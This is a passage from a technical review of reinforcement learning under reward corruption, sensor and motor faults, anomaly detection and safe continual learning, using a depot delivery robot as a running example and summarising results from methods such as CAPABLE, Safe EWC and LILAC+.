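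Verification would also show whether the routes had really swapped. Suppose each delivery earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. About 25 verified deliveries on A would typically give odds of around 100 to 1 in favor of the correct average, whether that is 0.8 or 0.5. If the routes had swapped, the robot would have lost about 7.5 in reward while checking, instead of 30.

Sometimes the designer knows exactly how the signal is distorted. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) studies rewards that change abruptly and are observed through a known corruption function, such as random changes to customers' answers that protect their privacy. If each yes-or-no answer has a 20 percent chance of being flipped, a true average of 0.8 appears as 0.68, and a true average of 0.5 still appears as 0.5. A lasting fall in the observed average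 from 0.68 to 0.5 must reflect a real change, because the distortion has stayed the same.

### Which assumptions a robot can check

All these methods need an assumption about the size, duration or source of the corruption. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, allow errors from outliers, mislabelled data or malicious interference, but their guarantee gets worse as the total error grows. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) allows errors of any size, but each reward must have less than a 50 percent chance of being corrupted. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends this approach to false readings of the next state, but leaves some error that grows with the probability of corruption.

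| Assumption | What a deployed robot could check |
|---|---|
| Total corruption is small | Compare a random sample of rewards with trusted records |
| Corruption is brief | Look at how long past faults lasted, though the current one may last longer |
| Fewer than half the rewards are corrupt | Use the same sample, and check whether errors come in runs |
| The distortion is known | Test the sensor with a known input, and repeat the test regularly |
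| At most $q$ sources are corrupt | Look for disagreements, which can disprove the assumption |
| One source is always correct | Test that source against an independent one |

Random audits are the most direct way to measure the amount of corruption, but it takes many audits to show that corruption is very rare. If 300 randomly chosen deliveries contain no scoring errors, the depot can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Over a million deliveries, that still allows 10,000 errors. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would take about 3,000 audits without an error. The audits also miss errors on routes the robot avoids, even though $C$ includes them.

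Engineers can check a sensor more cheaply by giving it an input whose correct reading they already know. They can test the speed sensor over a measured ten metres, and they can send the scoring computer a delivery whose correct score they know. Like any deliberate test, this may miss a fault that appears only in other conditions, such as on one route.

The number of corrupt sources is harder to check because sources can fail together. If the scan, the receipt and the camera image all pass through the same computer, a single software error can make all three show the same wrong route. Engineers can look for such shared parts and deliberately introduce a fault to see which records change together, and those records should get only one vote between them.

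## Who decides which conditions are normal and which are faults?

Before an agent can sort whole situations into normal and faulty, someone must decide which category each situation belongs to, much as an engineer who tests a speed sensor over a measured ten metres has already decided which reading is correct. Most designers either list the normal conditions in advance or trace each surprise to a part of the machine. A few leave the judgement to an expert or a language model.

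### A declared split

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a set of contexts, each of which fixes the transition probabilities and the states that can occur. They divide this set into a normal part and an anomalous part with no overlap. A detector assigns each context a density $p$, and a suitable detector must satisfy

$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{normal}} \text{ and } c' \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{anomalous}}$$

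In other words, every normal context must score higher than every anomalous one.

Suppose the depot's engineers classify a dry yard and an icy yard as normal and a failing speed sensor as an anomaly. If the yard is icy on 5 days a year and the sensor fails on 10, a detector that uses these frequencies as densities will give the sensor fault a higher density than the ice, which violates the condition. The engineers could fix this by changing either the detector or their list, and the condition gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Some $p$ satisfies the condition for any way of splitting a finite list of contexts, so the condition can test whether a detector matches a split but not whether the split is right. Müller and colleagues take the split as given.

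Müller and colleagues add that an agent normally trains in only some of the normal contexts and has to infer which context it is in. They therefore restate the problem as detecting whether the context is familiar, which is different from detecting whether it is normal. The first frost is unfamiliar to a robot that trained in summer, even if its engineers declared ice normal. A sensor that was already failing during training would be familiar despite being faulty. Müller and colleagues set this case aside for simplicity.

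### Ignoring the landscape and missing the fire

Training an agent to cope with variety often means teaching it to ignore whatever doesn't affect its task. One method treats two states as equivalent if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states. Müller and colleagues point out that this can discard information about danger. In their example, a self-driving car's only goal is to get from one place to another on the highway. The landscape doesn't affect that goal, so the car may ignore the first signs of a forest fire. A separate anomaly detector could detect them and alert an operator.

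The problem is worst when the detector relies on the agent's own internal features. If the car's network maps views with and without smoke to the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. A detector that works directly from the camera images avoids this, but it may also react to every new billboard.

Adapting to everything new has a similar effect, because each new situation soon becomes familiar. Müller and colleagues recommend an agent that acts sensibly in new conditions and still reports them, and they suggest that a continual learner could use an anomaly score to decide whether to keep adapting. One score would not be enough for the depot robot, because ice and a failing sensor can be equally unusual. Müller and colleagues also leave open whether methods that help an agent generalise make anomalies harder to detect.

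They also object that researchers test detectors on artificial anomalies, such as random noise, upside-down images or observations from a different environment. They would prefer anomalies that belong to the setting, such as road workers or unfamiliar traffic signs. Later work has only partly addressed this. Nasvytis and colleagues added noise that was structured over time, so a detector had to use whole sequences, but they still generated the noise from a formula. Zollicoffer and colleagues changed the rules of games, which is closer to a real change of task, though they chose each change themselves. Domberg and Schildbach made a real physical change by putting socks on their model car, but this barely affected their detector's observation residual.

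However, an anomaly that is easy to simulate can still matter. Müller and colleagues suggest that it may not be worth detecting when a sensor's readings are multiplied by a constant, because designers can anticipate this and train a policy to tolerate it. The depot robot's failing sensor, which reports 70 percent of the true speed, has this kind of fault. Training on randomly scaled readings would help the robot only if something else, such as the time it takes to travel between two markers, revealed its true speed.

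### The operational design domain

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles write down the conditions their system must handle, called its operational design domain. According to Müller and colleagues, practitioners use this domain to specify which variations a system should cope with, such as any weather or any amount of traffic. The depot robot's domain might be paved ground, loads of up to 50 kilograms, and temperatures from −10 to 35 °C.

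A written domain can settle what the engineers must deliver to the customer. For example, a robot that parks until spring to avoid ice is responding correctly if the domain excludes ice, but isn't doing its job if the domain includes it.

But the robot still has to work out whether it is inside the domain. The temperature range above implicitly allows ice, and at −2 °C the yard may be dry or icy. A speed reading of 0.7 could come from an icy yard, which is inside the domain, or from a sensor fault on dry ground, which a list of surroundings doesn't cover. The engineers could add "all sensors accurate to within 5 percent", but then something has to check the sensors. They also can't list a condition nobody has thought of, such as spilled cooking oil.

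### Locating the fault and working around it

Control engineers usually start from the machine's parts. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani et al., 2026) describes two main strategies for handling faults. Passive methods use a controller that tolerates a predefined set of faults, while active methods diagnose the fault and then reconfigure the controller. Both need an explicit model of the fault.

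Diagnosis works best with several overlapping measurements, because different faults disturb different combinations of them. Suppose the depot robot also has a counter that measures how fast its wheels turn and a downward-facing camera that measures its speed over the ground. The table shows the differences, in metres per second, when the robot sends its usual command for a speed of 1.0.

| Cause | Wheel speed minus command | Speed sensor minus wheel speed | Speed sensor minus camera |
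|---|---|---|---|
| Worn motor | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Icy floor | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Failing speed sensor | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Camera reads 30 percent low | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

Each cause leaves its own pattern, so the robot can identify the cause during ordinary driving. Ice and a failing speed sensor would leave the same pattern if the robot had no camera. The table also covers only one cause at a time. If the yard is icy and the camera reads 0.3 too high, the pattern is the same as for a failing speed sensor on dry ground.

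Once the system has located a weak part, it can shift work to the others. Khoshnazar and colleagues tested a standard method of this kind on a simulated arm with seven joints. It compares recent commands with the resulting movements to estimate how well each joint responds, and then gives more of the motion to the responsive joints. A common form of the calculation is

$$\dot q = W J^{\top} \big(J W J^{\top} + \lambda^2 I\big)^{-1} v$$

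Here $v$ is the desired velocity of the arm's hand and $\dot q$ is the list of joint speeds that should produce it. The matrix $J$ describes how each joint moves the hand in the current pose, $W$ contains a weight for each joint's responsiveness, and $\lambda$ is a small number that prevents extreme commands. If two joints can move the hand equally well along a line, each normally provides half the motion, but if one locks and its weight falls to zero, the other provides all of it.

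When one joint locked, this method raised the arm's success rate from 24.8 to 32.9 percent. For four other joints, the rate rose from 41.6 to 61.3 percent. But on a healthy arm, the method lowered it from 91.4 to 81.6 percent.

### Faults as changes to learn from

Khoshnazar and colleagues note that robots are usually halted once a system detects a fault. Reinforcement learning researchers have instead treated the fault as a change of task and let the robot learn. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to do this in simulation, with 30 runs of each. The methods differed in whether the agent kept its old policy and whether it kept its stored experience. The experiments assumed that something else had already detected the fault.

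The table gives mean returns for a four-legged robot that has a damaged rear leg and learns with the PPO algorithm. The first two columns are for agents that kept everything, and the last is for agents that discarded everything. In the simulation, 300,000 steps last about four hours.

| Damage | Old policy, no learning | Old policy, 300,000 steps of learning | New policy, 300,000 steps of learning |
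|---|---|---|---|
| Hip can move only 10 degrees | 3,075 | 4,159 | 527 |
| Ankle can move only 5 degrees | 1,200 | 2,139 | 649 |
| Lower leg broken off halfway | 811 | 2,374 | 665 |
| Lower leg broken but still attached | 6,167 | 5,464 | 561 |

Agents that kept the old policy did far better in the first few hours, but after 30 million steps, or about 17 days, agents that had started afresh did about as well. The last row is the most useful for deciding when to adapt, because the old policy earned more reward before any further learning than after four hours of it. Although the leg was plainly faulty, the robot did not urgently need to learn a new way to walk.

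Schoepp and colleagues also tested SAC, an algorithm that reuses a large store of past experience. After 300,000 steps with the broken but attached leg, agents that kept both their policy and their store scored 5,842, compared with 4,627 for those that kept only the policy. When the lower leg had broken off, agents that kept the store did worse, scoring 1,751 compared with 2,312 for those that discarded it. Schoepp and colleagues suggest that old experience helps while it still matches how the machine moves. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the best treatment of old data also depended on the change.

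### Do sensor faults need a different response?

Schoepp and colleagues included one sensor fault, on a simulated arm that had to reach a target. The shoulder's position sensor froze at a fixed value while the arm itself worked normally. They compared this with a mechanical fault in which the elbow overshot every command by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. Returns on this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

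With the slipping elbow, PPO reached about −0.7 after 50,000 steps (just over half an hour), whether or not it kept the old policy. With the frozen sensor, agents that kept the old policy improved only from −47.8 to −47.3, while those that discarded it reached about −20. SAC ended near −23 with every strategy.

So for PPO the sensor fault did require a different response, which was to start again. This may be because a policy that has settled on precise movements tries too few alternatives to learn that one of its inputs is now meaningless. The evidence comes from one sensor fault on one simulated arm, and the pattern did not appear with SAC.

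Even the best result with the frozen sensor was much worse than the result with the slipping elbow. All four strategies kept feeding the frozen reading to the policy instead of removing it or estimating the shoulder's position from other measurements, so the experiment doesn't show whether rejecting the reading would have worked better than learning with it. Relearning also needs a reward that doesn't depend on the failed sensor.

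### Measuring what still works

Khoshnazar and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't have to identify the type or cause of a motor fault. Their method, CAPABLE, estimates how much of each commanded movement a joint still carries out. It leaves the robot model OpenVLA-OFT unchanged and adds a small correction to the model's commands. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correction to each arm command is at most 0.1.

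CAPABLE estimates what each joint can do from the last 16 steps of commands and movements. The same network processes each joint's history, so what it learns from one locked joint can apply to another. Training also rewards accurate predictions of how the joints and the hand will move. The main experiment trained the method with four joints that could lock, then tested it on a fifth that never failed in training. The table gives success rates over 28 simulated tasks. The middle column is for a network of equal size that processed all the joints' histories together.

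| Condition | No correction | Joint histories processed together | CAPABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy arm | 91.4% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| Locked joint that also failed in training | 41.6% | 73.8% | 86.7% |
| Locked joint that never failed in training | 24.8% | 41.9% | 59.3% |
| That same joint with a weakened motor | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| That same joint with a restricted range | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

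CAPABLE therefore transfers well to a new joint with the same kind of fault. It loses its advantage when the fault is partial or depends on the joint's position. On a physical arm, it succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 13 of 30 for the other network. In those trials, however, software held the joints still to simulate motor failure.

Another method in the comparison received the identity of the faulty joint and extra information about the task. It reached 62.8 percent on the joint that never failed in training, only 3.5 points more than CAPABLE. An exact diagnosis may therefore add little for locked joints, although the two methods differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

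This approach depends on accurate readings of what each joint did. If a position sensor froze, its readings would show no movement after a command, just as they would if the joint had locked. If the robot calculates its hand's position from the joint sensors, that position would be wrong too. All six kinds of fault in the experiments affected movement rather than sensing, so the results don't show how CAPABLE would respond to a faulty sensor.

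In *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics*, Sufiyan, Golestan and colleagues (2025) also treated faults as situations to adapt to. They simulated four malfunctions on a robot arm and tested generative flow networks, which sample sequences of actions in proportion to their reward. The networks adapted significantly faster than standard reinforcement learning algorithms and reached comparable final performance.

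### When "task" means a new kind of normal

Researchers in continual anomaly detection define tasks by what is normal. *Lifelong Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Corizzo and colleagues, 2023) defines a "concept" as one self-consistent kind of normal behaviour, together with the anomalies that occur alongside it. In the earlier heart-monitor example, resting and jogging are separate concepts.

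They distinguish three settings by how much information the detector receives. In a concept-aware setting, it receives the identity of the active concept and the times when each concept begins and ends. In a concept-incremental setting, it receives only the times when the concept changes. In a concept-agnostic setting, it receives none of this information, as with the depot robot. Storing old concepts reduces the number of updates if those concepts return. With four concepts that each recur 100 times, a detector that stores them needs 4 updates, while one that always discards them needs 400.

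A change of date or user doesn't necessarily start a new task. In *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo, 2026), a boundary between periods $t$ and $t'$ counts only if the distribution of normal data materially changes. With $X$ for an observation and $Y = 0$ for the label "normal", the boundary marks no new task if

$$P_t(X \mid Y=0) \approx P_{t'}(X \mid Y=0)$$

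By this criterion, Monday and Tuesday in a dry yard are one task, but a dry week and an icy week may be two.

The criterion sets no minimum size for a material change. In practice, the 2026 framework trains separate detectors on each candidate task and tests them on all the others. It drops a task if detectors from more than two other tasks can reach 90 percent of the best score achieved by a detector trained on that task. It also treats two tasks as redundant if detectors trained on either one perform almost identically on other tasks, or if detectors trained on other tasks perform almost identically on both. Which tasks count as distinct therefore depends on the designer's choice of detectors as well as on the data.

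The framework does find tasks that differ. The longest of its five benchmarks has 13 tasks from three cybersecurity datasets. Scores again measure how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal data, and guessing would score 50 percent. One type of detector scored 95.6 percent with a separate copy for each task, but only 42.9 percent when one copy trained on all the tasks in sequence. Replaying stored examples from earlier tasks raised the single copy's score to 82.6 percent.

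The criterion's weakness for the depot robot is that it relies on the label $Y$, so someone must decide which readings are normal before it can detect a change in what is normal. The cybersecurity datasets already identify which network traffic was an attack, but the robot's engineers would have to label its readings themselves. Readings from a failing speed sensor or from driving on ice would form a new task if the engineers labelled them as normal, but not if they labelled them as anomalies.

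### Asking an expert or a language model

*Design of Explainability Module with Experts in the Loop* (He, Huang and Sick, 2022) proposes leaving a person to decide which conditions are normal and which are faults. Software scores and displays unusual data, then suggests a response and one of four categories taken from earlier work. An expert decides whether the model should learn from the data.

| Category | Typical sign | Suggested response |
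|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | One sensor behaves abnormally | Substitute data from a closely related sensor |
| Component failure | Several loosely related sensors in one component behave abnormally | Keep the data for analysis and repair, but don't learn from them |
| System failure | Several components show faults | Usually the same as for a component failure |
| Concept drift | Prediction errors start to grow after a change in the data's distribution | Learn the new conditions |

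This is unusual because the response depends on the cause. The design also allows for regular interventions that look like faults. For example, operators shut down wind turbines in very high winds, and the model could learn these shutdowns if they are long and periodic.

The suggested signs can mislead, though. On ice, the depot robot's wheel counter still reads 1.0 and only the speed sensor's reading changes, to 0.7. An expert who followed the first row would diagnose a sensor failure and replace the correct 0.7 with the wheel counter's 1.0, so the robot would keep braking too late. Following the second row would also keep the robot from learning to drive with a worn motor, although the leg and joint experiments show that adapting to damage can work well. The paper by He and colleagues presents a conceptual design with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often experts would choose correctly.

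A human expert also takes time. *CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) uses a large language model instead. The system forecasts a stream of measurements and flags readings far outside the forecast's usual range. If the forecast's quartiles are 0.95 and 1.05 metres per second, for example, it flags anything below 0.80 or above 1.20. The language model then examines the data before and after the flagged reading and classifies it as a one-off event or part of a sustained shift. The system fine-tunes its forecasting model on the sustained shifts.

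The fine-tuned model detected anomalies better than the original, fixed model on most datasets in a standard benchmark. This comparison tests the fine-tuning and the judge together, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

Ice and a failing speed sensor can both cause lasting shifts, so checking whether a shift lasts doesn't distinguish them. A judge that correctly classified the sensor's false readings as lasting would send them to be learned. CALM handles one stream at a time. A language model that also received the weather forecast and the maintenance log might distinguish the two better, because those records contain evidence that the readings lack.

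The table sets out what each criterion needs to know and a case in which it fails on the depot robot.

| Criterion | What it needs to know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Declared set, such as an operational design domain | Every condition that counts as normal, and which one holds now | Nobody listed spilled oil, and a reading of 0.7 doesn't show whether the yard or the sensor changed |
| Located cause | A model of each fault, and enough independent measurements | Without the camera, ice and a failing speed sensor leave the same pattern |
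| Remaining capability | What each motor really did after each command | A wheel counter that reads low looks like a worn motor |
| Material change in normal data | Which readings are normal | A failing sensor becomes a new task if someone labels its readings normal |
| Expert's judgement | The likely cause, soon enough to act on it | The robot may slide into a wall before the expert answers |
| Language model's judgement | Records from outside the data stream | A permanent sensor fault counts as a sustained shift |

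## How can an agent stay safe while it adapts?

Even when the depot robot is right to learn from the ice, it has to keep driving on the ice while it learns, and its early attempts may end in a wall. Most research on this problem uses the constrained MDP, which adds one or more costs to an ordinary MDP and sets a limit on each. If $\mathcal{C}_j(s,a)$ is the $j$-th cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

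$$V^{\mathcal{C}_j}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i\, \mathcal{C}_j(s_i, a_i)\Big] \le d_j$$

from every starting state $s$. The left side is the expected discounted total of that cost, and $d_j$ is its limit. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step it spends within a metre of a person. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, being too close at every step adds up to 100, so a limit of 5 allows it at about one step in twenty. Extra deliveries can't make up for going over the limit, because the cost is separate from the reward.

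The limit applies to an average, which can hide rare but serious behaviour. A robot that keeps its distance in 95 of 100 runs and follows people around throughout the other five also averages 5. Rojas and Lee therefore study conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst outcomes. For this robot, the average over the worst 5 percent of runs is 100.

They prove that the usual ways of applying such measures over time don't suit an agent that never stops learning. For example, a measure with a fixed end date excludes everything after that date, and one with no end date requires the agent to have unlimited memory. They propose recomputing the risk from a recent stretch of experience. In a test with two states, their agent moved to the state with the better worst-case rewards after its tolerance for risk fell. But recent experience often won't include a rare accident. If a collision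 happens once in 10,000 deliveries, the last 1,000 deliveries contain none about 90 percent of the time.

### Old skills, old limits and a new task

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, adds a requirement to remember. While the agent is on task $\tau$, it looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi V^{(\tau)}_\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \epsilon & \text{on every earlier task } \kappa \\[4pt] V^{\mathcal{C}_j,(\kappa)}_\pi(s) \le d^{(\kappa)}_j & \text{on earlier tasks and the current one} \end{cases}$$

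$V^{(\kappa)}_\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $\kappa$, and $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy the agent found when it was on that task. The policy should maximize its return on the current task, lose at most $\epsilon$ of return relative to $\pi^*_\kappa$ on each earlier task $\kappa$, and keep every cost within its limit on both old and new tasks.

Sometimes no policy can meet all three conditions. Suppose brisk driving earns 100 in the dry yard and gentle driving earns 70, but only gentle driving meets the safety limit on ice. If the robot's observations don't distinguish dry ground from ice, it has to drive the same way on both. Brisk driving then breaks the limit on ice, and gentle driving loses 30 of the old return, which exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 10. A camera that showed the ice would remove the conflict. The conditions also apply from the first step of a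 new task, before the agent has any data from it.

To simplify the problem, Coursey and colleagues assume that changes are sudden and large, that the agent knows when each one happens, that the safety limits are averages it may occasionally exceed, and that forgetting is the main difficulty of continual learning. Knowing when the task changes simplifies the problem most, because a deployed robot would have to rely on a detector that can be late or wrong.

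### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Two of their three benchmarks use simulated running robots with a speed limit. Half-Cheetah has two legs and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above 3.21 metres per second. Ant has four legs and a limit of 2.62 metres per second. Each robot goes through eight periods of a million time steps each, in this order: whole, back leg or legs missing, whole, front missing, back missing, whole, front missing, whole.

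In the third benchmark, a robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence. Each task lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side.

The comparison includes eight methods, with five runs of each. PPO ignores costs and serves as the baseline. CPO restricts each update to changes that should keep the cost within its limit. PPO-Lag subtracts a penalty for cost and increases that penalty while the cost is too high. CPPO-PID adjusts the same penalty with a controller that reacts faster. Experience replay mixes old data into each update.

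The other three use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to network weights that mattered on earlier tasks. For each earlier task, it adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, \big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value at the end of the earlier task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly the weight affected the policy's choices on that task. For the same penalty, a weight with 100 times the importance can move only a tenth as far.

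Coursey and colleagues propose two versions of EWC that also take cost into account. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. In Half-Cheetah, where the reward is roughly the agent's speed, the agent would gain from breaking the speed limit only if it ran faster than about 8.2 metres per second. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to $F_i$ by one plus its cost. A step above the speed limit therefore counts half as much as a safe one, so the agent can more easily change weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

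In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a share of the reward the agent gained by learning. Cost is the average total cost per visit to a task.

| Method | Half-Cheetah reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
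| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | Ran out of memory | – | – |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots. Its lead over CPO is clear on Ant but well within the variation between runs on Half-Cheetah. Experience replay forgot least and had a low cost on Half-Cheetah mainly because it learned so little, and a robot that moves slowly stays under the speed limit. Similarly, PPO's cost on Half-Cheetah was about 20,000 per visit when the robot was whole and about 1,000 when a leg was missing, so regaining the leg was more dangerous than losing it.

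The arm was much harder to control safely.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

No method combined a high success rate with a low cost. Safe EWC pushed the button in 39 percent of attempts, turned off the tap in 3 percent and never closed the drawer. Its low forgetting score means little because it had learned so little to begin with. Costs also varied so much between runs that the exact ranking is uncertain; the standard deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice the average.

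### Why safety and memory pulled against each other

EWC preserves behavior that previously earned reward, which included speeding for the running robots. On Ant, adding EWC to PPO raised the average reward by 11 percent and the safety cost by 20 percent. CF-EWC made unsafe habits easier to forget, but its training objective did not discourage the agent from relearning them.

The methods with cost limits had the opposite weakness. CPO kept costs fairly low while it was on a task, but it forgot more than any other method on all three benchmarks. When the arm moved from the tap to the button, CPO's cost jumped, although tipping the mug was just as bad as before. The cost jumped again when the button task came back. CPO's greater forgetting may not be entirely due to poor retention, because it uses a different underlying algorithm from the other methods and learned faster on Ant, so it had more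 performance to lose.

Safe EWC avoided these jumps because it puts the cost into the reward, so it protects weights that were useful for safe behaviour. But a mug on its side then reduces the reward by 450 units at every step, and the easiest way for the arm to avoid this penalty is to stay away from the mug, even though it has to reach past the mug to do anything useful.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. On Half-Cheetah, the reward, forgetting and cost match those of plain PPO with EWC to the last printed digit. The penalty more likely had no effect than was too weak, as they suggest. A recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

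They leave the effect of imperfect task detection as an open question, but it matters for their own method, Safe EWC, which measures the importance of each weight from the last episode before a boundary. An episode on the arm lasts 500 steps, so if the boundary were detected 500 steps late, that last episode would belong to the new task and the method would protect the wrong weights. A failing sensor could also trigger a false boundary and make the robot preserve what it had just learned from bad readings.

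### Limits that follow the conditions

A safety limit can also become outdated. Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in the survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* that designers can usually specify limits only for the first conditions an agent will meet, but the agent has to stay safe for its whole lifetime, including while it is still adjusting. For example, a stopping distance of two metres may be enough in the depot's dry yard but far too short on ice.

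Tomashevskiy's LILAC+, the method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, adjusts the agent's safety limits as conditions change. It estimates the current context, forecasts the next few, and uses both to build three kinds of constraint.

The context-based constraints set requirements such as the distance to the car in front. In the experiments, the context combines traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. The required distance grows when the forecast is for dense traffic.

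The adaptation-speed constraints compare how fast the context is expected to change with how fast the agent can adapt:

$$\rho_t = \frac{v^{\text{req}}_t}{v^{\text{cap}}_t + \epsilon}, \qquad v^{\text{req}}_t = \frac{1}{H}\, \Delta(\hat\kappa_{t+H}, \hat\kappa_t)$$

$\Delta$ measures the difference between the context forecast for $H$ steps ahead, $\hat\kappa_{t+H}$, and the current estimate, $\hat\kappa_t$. The capacity $v^{\text{cap}}_t$ is based on the largest recent change that the system recovered from without using its fallback, and $\epsilon$ here is a small number that prevents division by zero. When $\rho_t$ is above 1, the system tightens the limits before anything has gone wrong.

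The budget constraints turn a total allowance into a limit for each step. If $B_t$ is the safety budget left and $N_t$ the number of steps left, the limit (without the small constant that prevents division by zero) is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t\,(1 + \alpha R_t + \beta E_t)}$$

where $R_t$ is the predicted risk, $E_t$ is the amount by which $\rho_t$ exceeds 1 (or zero if it doesn't), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and no predicted risk, each step may cost up to 0.1. If $\alpha R_t$ rises to 1, the limit falls to 0.05. If the context is also changing twice as fast as the agent can adapt and $\beta$ is 1, it falls to 0.033.

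If the policy selects an action that violates any of the three kinds of constraint, the system substitutes a permitted action or a cautious fallback.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ in a simulator where a car merges onto a busy motorway. The table gives averages over 30 runs under strong changes in traffic.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
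| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints alone removed 97 percent of the violations. LILAC+ removed two-thirds of the rest and lowered the reward by another 8 percent. It also had fewer violations than either alternative under kinds of change that were absent from training. In all these tests, however, its detector read the true context from the simulator, so the agent received a correct description of even new kinds of change, which a real car would not get.

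*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* tests the adaptation-speed idea separately, with a context that the agent infers from its own data. In the thousand steps after a switch, 6.9 percent of steps were unsafe without protection, 5.1 percent when the system only blocked risky actions, and 4.4 percent when it also adjusted the reward. Blocking alone was better at limiting the worst bursts of violations, with a peak rate of 3.4 percent compared with 5.4 percent for the combination.

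These figures are weak evidence about recovery from a single change, because the context had a 50 percent chance of switching at every step. A window of a thousand steps therefore contained about 500 further switches. Without protection, the rate of unsafe steps was almost the same 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch as in the first thousand.

### When the agent misreads the conditions

LILAC+ guarantees that the chosen action satisfies the constraints, provided that at least one permitted action exists and the system applies its rules correctly. The guarantee holds even when the context estimate is wrong, but the constraints may then be wrong for the actual situation. For example, an agent that mistakes dense traffic for light traffic can obey every limit and still follow the next car too closely.

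An agent can also put itself in danger by mistakenly adopting a stricter limit. Suppose the depot robot's speed sensor starts to read 30 percent low. The robot concludes that the yard is icy and lowers its speed limit from 1.0 to 0.8 metres per second. It then speeds up until the sensor reads 0.8, but its true speed is now 1.14, which is above the original limit. If the robot measures its safety costs with the same sensor, it will still record no use of its safety budget.

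Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, removes the direct view of the simulator. A network infers the context from the first moments of each episode and another forecasts how it will change. The system then draws a region of plausible contexts $\mathcal{Z}_k$ around each forecast, making it large enough to have contained a chosen share of recent outcomes. It accepts a planned sequence of actions only if

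$$\min_{k \le n}\; \inf_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_k} \big( \hat d(s_{t+k}, z) - \epsilon \big) \ge 0$$

Here $\hat d$ is a deliberately low forecast of the car's clearance from other vehicles, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The plan must keep enough clearance at each of the next $n$ steps, even in the worst plausible context. If no plan can do this, the car falls back on an action such as braking in its lane.

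Tomashevskiy removed parts of this system to see what each contributed. The table gives collision rates on the merging task when the context changed after 30 percent of episodes, more often than in the conditions used to tune the system.

| System | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on the current context | 2.74% |
| With forecasts but no calibrated uncertainty | 2.03% |
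| Full system | 0.21% |

Allowing for errors in the context estimate reduced collisions about tenfold, while forecasting the context reduced them only by about a quarter. A robot that could be wrong about its yard may therefore benefit more from planning for a range of possible conditions than from a better single estimate.

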